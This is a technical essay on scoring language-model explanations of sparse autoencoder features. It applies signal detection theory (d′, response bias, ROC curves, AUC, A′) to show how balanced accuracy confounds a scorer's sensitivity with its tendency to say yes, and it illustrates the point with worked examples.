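# Separating sensitivity from response bias when scoring explanations of model internals

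## How does a detection test score an explanation, and how can a vague one pass?

Automated interpretability is a field of AI research that uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. A typical description is a sentence or less, such as "words for positions in American football." Researchers have no correct descriptions to compare these with, so they test them with a language model too. They give the model a description and a batch of passages, and ask it which passages activated the part. The share of right answers is the description's score. Researchers use these scores to decide which descriptions to trust, and anyone who proposes a new way of dividing a network into parts is likely to cite them as evidence that it is better.

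### Features and sparse autoencoders

Neurons were the first parts of language models that researchers described in this way. A neuron is one unit in a layer of a network, and it outputs a number for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. Most neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large one. It takes the list of numbers *x* that makes up the large model's state at one layer and turns it into a much longer list *f*, nearly all of whose entries are zero. From *f* it rebuilds an approximation *x̂* of the original. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, the two steps are

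*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*,

where *E* and *D* are learned matrices, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*f*ᵢ. The first term measures how far the reconstruction misses, and the second grows with the total activity in *f*, so that training drives most entries to zero. Each entry of *f* is a feature. The hope is that each feature, being rarely active, will stand for one thing. (Neurons count as features too in the discussion below; what matters is that the unit is active on some inputs and not on others.)

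Some features are easy to interpret. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that responds to misspellings such as "freind" and "adress". But autoencoders produce far more features than the roughly one hundred that researchers typically get through by hand. The autoencoder studied in the paper turns 3,584 numbers at a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features, and the paper puts the usual range at 16,384 to 262,144.

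### From activations to a score

Most researchers now follow a procedure that dates from 2024. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools, published an early version in a blog post that July. The full account, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), first appeared in October 2024.

For the detection test, Paulo and colleagues first ran the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. For each feature, they then showed a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages on which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer wrote a short explanation of what the passages had in common. A scorer, also a language model, then read the explanation and judged passages held back for scoring.

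In a detection test, the scorer sees whole, unmarked passages, five at a time in this set-up, and answers 1 for each passage where it predicts the feature fires and 0 for each of the others. The correct answer is 1 if at least one token in the passage activates the feature. The scorer doesn't have to say which token.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI's first version made the wrongly marked items by taking passages in which the feature was active and moving the marks to tokens that had not activated it.

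Simulation is the older method, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The language model reads the explanation and predicts a strength for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the actual strengths *a* and the simulated strengths *s*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

The simulation score equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activity and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Simulation is a more demanding test than detection and costs more. With 100 passages per feature and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection would cost $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 for the more expensive form.

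The three methods can give the same explanation very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe an explanation about web addresses containing query parameters that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer can accept an example because a web address is marked, whereas a simulator has to predict which part of the address the feature fires on. Detection ignores how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) isolates this problem with 80 synthetic features, each with two explanations that match on where the feature is active but differ on where it is more active. Detection can't distinguish the two because it only tests whether the feature is active.

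### Counting right and wrong answers

A yes-or-no judgment has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for invented answers on 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, the same split EleutherAI used for detection.

| | Feature active | Feature not active |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer answers yes | 45 (hits) | 4 (false alarms) |
| Scorer answers no | 5 (misses) | 16 (correct rejections) |
| Total | 50 | 20 |

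Five rates come out of these counts.

- The hit rate is the share of activating passages to which the scorer says yes: 45/50, or 90%. Machine learning calls this recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-activating passages to which it says yes: 4/20, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of its yes answers that are right: 45/49, or 92%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 61/70, or 87%.
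- Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of non-activating passages correctly rejected: (90% + 80%)/2, or 85%.

Hit rate and false-alarm rate each use one column of the table, so adding passages of one kind doesn't change the rate calculated from the other kind. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they shift when a researcher changes the mix of passages, even if the scorer treats each kind exactly as before.

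### The word "stop"

EleutherAI illustrates how an explanation can be too broad or too narrow, using a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Saying that the feature responds to "stop" is too broad, because it also covers many other uses of "stop". Saying that it responds to "stop" after "don't" is too narrow, because it leaves out "won't". On ordinary text, the broad explanation should have a high hit rate and low precision, while the narrow one should have a low hit rate and high precision.

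Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of a million passages contain "stop", and that it follows "don't" in 60 of them and "won't" in 40. A scorer that applies the broad explanation faithfully to all million passages will give 1,000 yes answers, of which 100 are right, a precision of 10%. The narrow explanation yields 60 yes answers, all of them right, but misses the other 40 passages.

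If the detection test uses 50 activating passages and 20 drawn at random from the rest, there is about a 98% chance that none of the 20 contains "stop", because fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining passages do. In that case the broad explanation gets every item right, so its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 100%. The narrow explanation matches about 30 of the 50 activating passages and none of the other 20, for an accuracy of 71% and a balanced accuracy of 80%. The broad explanation therefore scores higher, even though nine in ten of the passages it matches in real text are not activating, while all the passages the narrow one matches are.

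The broad explanation passes because the 20 random passages never test it, not because the score is miscalculated. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random sample of the rest is very diverse and can seldom show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. Hard negatives, which are passages chosen to resemble the activating ones, would expose the difference. Without them, even measures more refined than accuracy can miss it.

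A vague explanation can also pass a simulation test. EleutherAI notes that a simulator given the broad explanation could mark "stop" wherever it occurs and still reach a high correlation. The group also gave a language model only the explanation and asked it to write ten passages that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the 300 explanations examined, the passages failed to do so. Some of these failures may be due to the writing model, but others look like the "stop" case, where the explanation omits the context the feature depends on.

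Very vague explanations are easier to catch than moderately vague ones. Paulo and colleagues report one that described only verbs that "link a subject to additional information", usually in formal or descriptive prose. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the marked tokens were such verbs, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Almost any English sentence contains a linking verb, so the scorer mistook random passages for ones that activate the feature. An over-broad explanation is most likely to pass when it covers more than the feature does but still describes something rare in most text, such as the word "stop".

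### What a scorer earns by always saying yes

A vague explanation can also pass simply because the test has more activating than non-activating passages. With 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, a scorer that ignores the explanation and answers yes to everything gets 50 out of 70 right, an accuracy of 71%. The narrow explanation above had the same accuracy.

Always answering yes scores even higher on some other mixes. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations, stores fuzzing runs with 20 activating and 5 non-activating examples each, according to Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, so always answering yes would be 80% accurate there. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. Always answering yes has a hit rate of 100% but rejects nothing, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% on both sets, the same as a coin toss.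 EleutherAI adopted balanced accuracy because of its uneven mix, and Chen also uses it to score the Neuronpedia runs.

A vague explanation can push a scorer toward answering yes to everything, though no working scorer goes that far. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features active in only one language. For one English-specific feature, the explainer described "a wide variety of conversational and narrative fragments", with filler words, pronouns and references to people and places, but didn't mention English. A scorer given that explanation could reasonably answer yes to almost any conversation in any language.

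A scorer can also be biased toward saying no. SAEBench, a common benchmark for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen and colleagues, uses plain accuracy as its interpretability score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the test set: two passages with the feature's strongest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten drawn at random. If the feature is inactive on all ten random passages, a scorer that always says no gets 10 out of 14 right, which is again 71%. Opposite biases may therefore produce the same score on different tests.

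### Narrow and broad explanations, and where they come from

How broad an explanation is depends partly on which passages the explainer saw. Paulo and colleagues compared explainers that saw only the passages that activated a feature most strongly with explainers that saw passages from across its range of activation. They tested both sets of explanations on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones.

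Explanations written from the top passages were concise and specific. They led to fewer false alarms, but their hit rate was lower and fell faster as activations weakened. One feature was related to buffers. The explainer described things that separate or protect one thing from another when given the top passages, and added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy when given the whole range. This suggests that the feature was largely about the letters. The fuller explanation scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one 0.74.

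Sampling the whole range can also make an explanation worse. One feature was active on descriptions of food and leftovers. The explanation based on its top passages identified this and scored 0.89. The one based on the whole-range sample was a muddled description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and it scored 0.54, barely above chance. On average, explanations from wider samples still scored higher on both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest activations, which was common practice at the time, would not reveal the weakness of the narrow explanations.

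The pattern seems to show up in later work. Andrylie and colleagues wrote explanations from each feature's 40 top-activating examples and tested them on 50 activating passages, spread over the whole range, and 50 non-activating ones. They report an average accuracy of 0.74, precision of 0.85 and recall (the hit rate) of 0.64. With equal numbers of each kind of passage, the precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 11%, which is approximate because both are averages over languages and two kinds of test. The scorer missed about a third of the activating passages and seldom raised a false alarm, which is what one would expect from narrow explanations but would not be visible from accuracy alone.

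Plain accuracy remains in use. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ask whether features that reappear each time an autoencoder is retrained are easier to explain than features that do not. They use the SAEBench procedure, define the detection score as accuracy, and find that perfect scores are about 4.5 times as common among the stable features. Their appendix lists the test passages for each feature as two with top activations, ten sampled by importance and two random. If that is right, answering yes to every passage would score 12 out of 14, or 86%, which is higher than the mean scores of 81.8% and 85.0% that they report for two autoencoders. The listing may be a mistake, since SAEBench uses two importance-sampled passages and ten random ones. In that case, answering no to every passage would score 71%.

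This problem does not invalidate the comparison between stable and unstable features, because the same test was used for both. But explanations of unstable features tend to name fragments of spelling, such as the substring "wr" at the start of a word, while those of stable features more often name phrases and grammatical roles. A scorer might well answer yes more readily to one kind than to the other, and the resulting difference in accuracy would look like a difference in how well the explanations work.

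### Four things in one number

Write *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and π for the share of test passages on which the feature is active. Then

accuracy = π*H* + (1 − π)(1 − *F*).

A researcher wants to use *H* and *F* to measure sensitivity, which is how well the scorer, given the explanation, tells activating passages from non-activating ones. But both rates also depend on the scorer's criterion, the amount of evidence it requires before answering yes. Lowering the criterion raises both hits and false alarms without making the scorer any better at telling the passages apart.

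Accuracy depends on the test set's base rate through π. A narrow explanation might have *H* = 60% and *F* = 0, and a broad one *H* = 95% and *F* = 40%. On 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, the broad one scores higher, 85% to 71%. On a set with SAEBench's proportions, 4 activating to 10 non-activating, the narrow one scores higher, 89% to 70%. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by fixing π at one half, but it still depends on the criterion.

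The choice of examples affects *H* and *F* but does not appear in the formula. Weakly activating passages are harder to recognise than strong ones, and a non-activating passage without the word "stop" is easier to reject than one with it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of changing the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation with the effect of switching to a different type of autoencoder. Together, the first four accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, on both models tested and for every scoring method. Detection was the most stable of the four scoring methods, but when a fresh set of activating examples was drawn from the same text, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much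 as chance would predict, or less.

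## How does signal detection theory separate sensitivity from response bias?

Signal detection theory is a set of statistical methods for measuring a scorer's sensitivity separately from its tendency to say yes. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published the theory in 1954 for detecting signals in noise, and a 1966 book by Green and Swets described how psychologists could apply it. Researchers have since used it to study many topics, such as recognition memory, lie detection and jury verdicts.

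Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example from medicine of why the separation matters. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which nobody could explain at the time. Part of the reason was that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. Two language models that score the same explanation could disagree for the same reason.

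### Evidence and a criterion

Suppose that each passage gives the scorer some amount of evidence, *x*, that the feature is active. Activating passages give more evidence on average than non-activating ones, but the amount varies within each kind. If the explanation is "words for positions in American football", a match report gives more evidence than a passing mention of a quarterback, and a non-activating passage about rugby gives more than one about tax law. The scorer answers yes whenever *x* is above its criterion.

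On a graph, the amounts of evidence form two overlapping distributions, with the non-activating passages on the left and the activating ones on the right. The hit rate *H* is the share of the right-hand distribution that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of the left-hand distribution above it. A more liberal criterion sits further left and raises both rates, while a more conservative one lowers both. The scorer can get more hits and fewer false alarms at once only if the distributions overlap less. Sensitivity is the distance between the distributions' peaks relative to their width, and response bias is determined by the position of the criterion.

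A researcher who runs a yes-or-no test sees only *H* and *F*. To convert these rates into distances, we have to assume a shape for the hills. In the simplest version of the theory, both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. For a proportion *p*, the function *z*(*p*) then gives the point on a bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so *z*(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so *z*(0.84) is about 1. Proportions below one half give negative values, such as −1.64 for *z*(0.05).

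Put the mean of the non-activating passages at 0, the mean of the activating ones at *d′*, and the criterion at *k*, all in standard deviations. The share of non-activating passages above *k* is *F*, which makes *z*(*F*) = −*k*. For the activating passages, *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *k*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The criterion *k* cancels out, so *d′* does not depend on where the scorer sets it. A *d′* of 0 means the scorer cannot tell the passages apart.

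The two hills cross halfway between their means, at *d′*/2, and a criterion at that point favours neither answer. The usual measure of bias, *c*, is the distance of the criterion from there:

*c* = *k* − *d′*/2 = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

A negative *c* means a bias toward yes, and a positive *c* means a bias toward no. Older work often used *β*, the height of the right-hand hill divided by that of the left-hand hill, both measured at the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now recommend *c*, partly because *β* changes when sensitivity changes and *c* does not.

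### Two explanations with one score

In an invented example, the scorer has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40 with explanation A, and a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 with explanation B.

For A, *z*(*H*) is 1.64 and *z*(*F*) is −0.25, so *d′* is 1.90 and *c* is −0.70. For B, *z*(*H*) is 0.25 and *z*(*F*) is −1.64, so *d′* is again 1.90 and *c* is +0.70. If the assumptions hold, the scorer tells the passages apart equally well with either explanation, but leans toward yes with A and toward no with B. The bias is large enough that, with A, the scorer says yes even at a level of evidence nearly four times as common among non-activating passages as among activating ones.

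Like *d′*, balanced accuracy is the same for both (77.5%), but only because their criteria happen to be equally far from the neutral point, on opposite sides. In the table below, *d′* stays at 1.90 and only the criterion changes.

| Criterion *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.38 (very conservative) | 0.33 | 0.01 | 66% |
| +0.70 (explanation B) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 77.5% |
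| 0 (neutral) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 83% |
| −0.70 (explanation A) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 77.5% |
| −1.79 (very liberal) | 0.997 | 0.80 | 60% |

Balanced accuracy can even rank a less sensitive explanation above a more sensitive one. A third explanation with a *d′* of only 1.60 and a neutral criterion would have a balanced accuracy of 79%, higher than A or B.

A related problem is that averaging hit and false-alarm rates over features can lower *d′*. Explanations A and B each have a *d′* of 1.90, but their average hit rate of 0.775 and average false-alarm rate of 0.225 give a *d′* of only 1.51. Stanislaw and Todorov advise researchers to pool answers only from people with comparable sensitivity and bias. In a detection test, it is safer to calculate *d′* for each feature and then average the results.

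### What balanced accuracy takes for granted

Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, argued that every measure of this kind depends on a model. Signal detection theory assumes bell curves that nobody has seen, but by this argument balanced accuracy also assumes a model, even though it just counts right answers. The model behind a measure can be found by plotting *H* against *F* and joining all the points where the measure has the same value. The measure is criterion-free only if real observers move along that line when their criterion changes.

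Balanced accuracy is (1 + *H* − *F*)/2, so when *H* is plotted against *F*, points with equal balanced accuracy lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets showed that such lines correspond to an observer with three internal states, who recognises some signals with certainty, rules out some non-signals with certainty and guesses about everything else. For A and B, *H* − *F* is 0.55. On this model, the scorer would be certain about 55% of the passages of each kind and would guess about the other 45%, saying yes to 89% of those with A and 11% with B. If it said yes to half of the uncertain passages, its balanced accuracy would still be 77.5%, whereas signal detection theory predicts 83%.

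Psychologists call models of this kind threshold theories. Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, contrasts their distinct states, such as "detect" and "undetect", with a continuous range of evidence that the observer divides with a criterion. Swets collected results from experiments on perception, memory and learning, and from lie detection, weather forecasting, information retrieval and medical diagnosis. The results traced curves, as the continuous model predicts, and the straight lines predicted by threshold theories fitted badly. Swets gave a near-failing grade of D to measures that imply a threshold, including *H* − *F* and plain accuracy. He gave *d′* a C, for a reason related to the widths of the hills, and the best of the area measures a B.

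On the same graph, the slope of the lines of equal accuracy depends on the proportion of signals in the test set. By Swets's formula, if a quarter of the items are signals, a hit rate of 100% with a false-alarm rate of 40% gives an accuracy of 70%. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 10% each give the same accuracy, even though equal rates mean no discrimination between signals and other items.

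Anyone who reports balanced accuracy as a measure of sensitivity assumes that language models scoring explanations don't behave like the observers in Swets's collection. That assumption can be tested empirically, and decades of data on other tasks count against it.

### Graded answers and the ROC curve

A yes-or-no test yields one pair of rates, a single point that cannot show how the rates would change if the scorer's criterion moved. Graded answers yield several points from the same test. The scorer rates each passage, say from 1 (surely not active) to 4 (surely active). The researcher then calculates the two rates three times, counting only 4 as a yes, then 3 and 4, then 2, 3 and 4. This gives three points, as if the scorer had taken the test three times with a different criterion each time. Here are invented ratings for 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages.

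| Rating | Activating passages | Non-activating passages | Hit rate, counting this rating and above as yes | False-alarm rate, counting this rating and above as yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ROC (receiver, or relative, operating characteristic) curve runs through these points from the bottom-left corner, where the scorer never says yes, to the top-right corner, where it always does. If the scorer cannot tell the passages apart, the curve follows the diagonal. The better it tells them apart, the closer the curve comes to the top-left corner, where every activating passage is a hit and there are no false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect discrimination. Joining the points in the example with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.86.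 This is slightly too low because the lines run below the curve between the points. A smooth curve through the same points gives 0.88.

Software will also return an AUC for yes-or-no answers. It joins the single ROC point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines, and the area underneath is (1 + *H* − *F*)/2. This equals balanced accuracy, so it depends on the criterion in the same way.

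Instead of collecting ratings, a researcher could try to move the criterion directly by telling the scorer to be strict in one run and lenient in the next. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this approach on small language models that answered factual questions. The evidence was the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its answer, and the paper measured how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. Prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answering did not produce graded shifts in the criterion, and the conservative prompt also lowered sensitivity. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did move the criterion, but it also raised the AUC by between 0.07 and 0.15 over the range tested and made the models' answers less accurate.

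There is a similar dispute about human observers. Balakrishnan and MacDonald (2001), in *Misrepresentations of signal detection theory and a model-free approach*, argue that when observers expect one category of image more often than another, they change how they take in the images rather than shift a criterion. They consider the theory's assumptions "fundamentally unsound". If they are right, comparisons between sets of instructions, or between test sets with different mixes of categories, may not separate sensitivity from bias cleanly. The objection seems weaker for ratings that one scorer gives under one set of instructions, since every point on the curve then comes from the same reading of the same passages. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* evaluates several ways of analysing confidence ratings, including alternatives proposed by Balakrishnan and colleagues, and finds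 area-based measures the most consistent.

### What the area means

AUC is the share of correct choices a scorer makes when it is shown many pairs of passages, one activating and one non-activating, and asked which passage in each pair activates the feature. This interpretation does not involve bell curves. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit the result to Green, who published it in 1964.

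The area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a random activating passage has more evidence than a random non-activating one. For a non-activating passage with evidence *x*, the chance that a random activating passage has more evidence is the hit rate the scorer would have with its criterion at *x*, which is the height of the ROC curve at that criterion. Across all non-activating passages, the corresponding false-alarm rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average of these heights is the area under the curve.

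To check this, the ratings above can be compared in 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The activating passage has the higher rating in 1,970 pairs, and the two ratings are equal in 352. Counting each tie as half gives 2,146 out of 2,500, or 0.86, the same as the area under the straight lines.

If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, AUC also follows from *d′*. The difference between the evidence from an activating passage and the evidence from a non-activating one has a mean of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that it is above zero is therefore

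AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of *z* and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. For A and B this is Φ(1.34), or 0.91. The scorer would choose the right passage from 91% of pairs, even though its balanced accuracy is 77.5% and could not exceed 83% at any criterion. Comparing two passages is easier than judging one alone, so an AUC of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85 are not equally good results.

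A forced choice between two passages involves no criterion for saying yes, but the scorer may still prefer one position. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, built a model for experiments with several alternatives because such preferences distort estimates of sensitivity. A language model, for example, may favour whichever passage comes first. Presenting each pair in both orders would reveal this preference but not fully correct for it, because a scorer with a preference still makes more mistakes across both orders than an impartial one with the same sensitivity.

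### Hills of different widths

Swets gave *d′* a grade of C because it is independent of the response criterion only if the two distributions have the same standard deviation, and in most data they do not. For features, the evidence from activating passages may well vary more than the evidence from random text, because those passages range from strong examples to marginal ones.

A yes-or-no test can't show whether the two distributions are equally wide, but a test with ratings can. Ratings give several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, which can be converted with *z* and plotted, hits against false alarms. If both distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line whose slope *s* is the standard deviation of the non-activating passages divided by that of the activating ones. A slope of 1 means equal widths. Swets found slopes mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, with some as low as 0.5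 or as high as 1.5. For language models, Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. At the standard temperature of 1.0, they ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and the two models trained to follow instructions had slopes further from 1 than the one that was not. These models were answering trivia questions, though, and slopes in detection tests could differ.

The index *d*ₐ allows for unequal widths. It divides the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two standard deviations (the square root of their mean square), and the formula is

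*d*ₐ = √[2/(1 + *s*²)] × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)].

With *s* = 1, *d*ₐ reduces to *d′*, and explanations A and B tie. With *s* = 0.6, A has a *d*ₐ of 2.18 and an AUC of 0.94, whereas B has a *d*ₐ of 1.50 and an AUC of 0.86. If the slope were well above 1, B would be the better explanation. The same two pairs of rates are therefore compatible with A and B being equally good, A being clearly better, or B being clearly better, and we cannot tell which from yes-or-no answers alone. I think this is the strongest argument for collecting graded answers.

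Cacioli defines *s* as above but prints the formula for the inverse ratio. With *s* = 0.6, the printed formula would swap the results for A and B, so anyone copying it should check which ratio *s* stands for. The error may be only in the printed text.

AUC is Φ(*d*ₐ/√2), the same formula as for *d′* but with *d*ₐ in its place. Swets calls the area under the fitted curve *A*_z and recommends it over the other measures he examined. In the rating example, the fitted line has a slope of 0.88, *d*ₐ is 1.65, and *A*_z is the 0.88 given earlier for the smooth curve. Macmillan and Creelman imagine the two distributions drawn on a sheet of rubber. Stretching the sheet sideways changes their shapes but leaves the same share of each one above the criterion, so the ROC curve stays the same. The assumption of normality therefore requires only that some stretching would make both distributions normal at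 once.

### Rates of 0 and 1

Short tests often produce a hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0. The broad explanation of the "stop" feature would usually produce both on EleutherAI's mix of passages. But *z*(1) is infinite and *z*(0) is minus infinity, so *d′* has no usable value. One widely used remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half an answer to each of the four cells of the table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections:

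*H* = (hits + 0.5)/(activating passages + 1) and *F* = (false alarms + 0.5)/(non-activating passages + 1).

Its advocates apply it to every table, even when no rate is extreme. The 1/(2*N*) rule, which Stanislaw and Todorov call the most common remedy, changes only the extreme rates. It replaces 0 with 1/(2*N*) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of passages used to calculate the rate.

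*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2*N*) rule by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of true *d′*, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the true *d′*, and on average it always underestimated it. The 1/(2*N*) rule could err in either direction. Both did worse when the criterion was extreme. With a true *d′* of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2*N*) rule gave an average *d′* of only 0.56, which rose to 0.95 with 400 trials. The corrected *d′* therefore still depends partly on response bias. A later comparison, *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task*, favours a "1/*N*" transformation and an adaptive form of the log-linear one.

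A correction cannot add information that the test did not collect. A scorer that makes no mistakes on 4 activating and 10 non-activating passages, the proportions in SAEBench, has a corrected *d′* of 2.97. With no mistakes on 50 and 20 passages, its corrected *d′* is 4.31. This difference comes entirely from the number of passages, so a researcher could learn nothing about the explanations by comparing the two values. Hautus recommends collecting ratings to reduce the need for corrections, since a researcher can merge neighbouring ratings until no rate is 0 or 1. An AUC calculated by counting pairs needs no correction, but it also reaches its maximum when the test is too easy.

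### A′ and the claim to be free of assumptions

Many researchers have wanted a measure that works from a single pair of rates, like *d′*, and makes no assumptions about distributions, like AUC. Pollack and Norman proposed one in 1964, now known as *A′*. They started from the single point on the ROC graph and drew straight lines through it from the corners. The lines mark off a region that must lie under any curve of the usual shape, a region that cannot, and two triangles that might. *A′* is the area of the first region plus half the area of the triangles. When *H* is at least as large as *F*,

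*A′* = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*)/[4*H*(1 − *F*)].

Macmillan and Creelman counted 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited *A′* or a related measure of bias. Of the 40 they sampled, 28 used the measures on data, and 25 of those justified the choice by saying the measures were non-parametric or made no assumptions about distributions.

Macmillan and Creelman show that the reason is mistaken. They rewrite the formula as

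*A′* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (balanced accuracy) × (1 − 1/*α*²),

where *α*² is the odds of a yes on activating passages divided by the odds of a yes on non-activating ones. When sensitivity is high, 1/*α*² is close to zero and *A′* is little more than balanced accuracy on another scale, with the same threshold model behind it. When sensitivity is low, *A′* behaves like a measure for logistic distributions, which are similar to normal ones. Pollack and Norman did not have either model in mind, but that does not make the measure free of them.

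The earlier table shows this effect. *d′* is 1.90 in every row and the true AUC is 0.91, but *A′* falls from 0.90 with the neutral criterion to 0.87 for explanations A and B, 0.82 with the very conservative criterion and 0.80 with the very liberal one. It still varies less than balanced accuracy does. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite work by Donaldson suggesting that *A′* may estimate sensitivity better than *d′* when the distributions are normal and differ in width.

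Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use *A′* to score the explanations that recommender systems give for their suggestions. A system might suggest a film, for example, and explain that it has some attribute the user may like. Such an explanation makes a claim about the film and a claim about the user, and Son and Bolton class each as a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection. They then calculate *A′* for sensitivity and *B″*_D for bias, and describe both as non-parametric. They tested four sets of 30 recommendations with explanations, ranging from random attributes to the output of a leading method. Under the stricter of their two ways of combining the claims, *A′* was 0.53 for the random set, about 0.87 for the two sets that were sound on only one kind of claim, and 0.97 for the leading method.

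Macmillan and Creelman's analysis applies to both measures, since *B″*_D is equivalent to the criterion's position in a model with logistic distributions. The ranking of the four sets probably still holds, because most of the bias values were near zero, and *A′* and *d′* tend to agree when the criterion is close to neutral. But Son and Bolton acknowledge that they did not vary the criterion, so their experiment is not evidence that *A′* would stay stable for explanations that claim too much or too little.

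Son and Bolton's printed formula also contains an error. When the false-alarm rate exceeds the hit rate, *A′* should fall below 0.5, but the formula adds a term that Stanislaw and Todorov subtract. For example, a hit rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60 should give 0.33, but the printed version gives 0.67. The random explanations scored 0.63 for their claims about films. If Son and Bolton used the formula as printed, those explanations could equally have done worse than chance, with a correct *A′* of 0.37.

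## When the scorer says yes too often, is the scorer or the explanation at fault?

A scorer can raise false alarms because it tends to say yes whatever it reads, or because the explanation covers passages on which the feature is inactive. Both problems raise the false-alarm rate, so a researcher who confuses them may discard a good explanation or accept one that is too broad. It also matters whether a stricter threshold would remove the false alarms, because some will remain at any threshold.

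### A dog feature explained as "animals"

Suppose a feature responds to dogs and the explainer describes it as "animals". The test set has 100 passages about dogs, which activate the feature, and 100 passages that don't. Of the non-activating passages, 20 are about other animals and 80 mention no animals. A scorer that applies the explanation faithfully says yes to every dog passage and to the 20 about other animals. Its hit rate is 100%, its false-alarm rate is 20%, and its balanced accuracy is 90%.

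Now let the scorer rate each passage from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as yes. The ratings below all lead to the same yes-or-no answers.

| | Dogs rated highest | All animals rated alike | Other animals rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the dog passages | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rating of the passages about other animals | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rating of the passages without animals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy, counting 3 and 4 as yes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
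| Best balanced accuracy at any threshold | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

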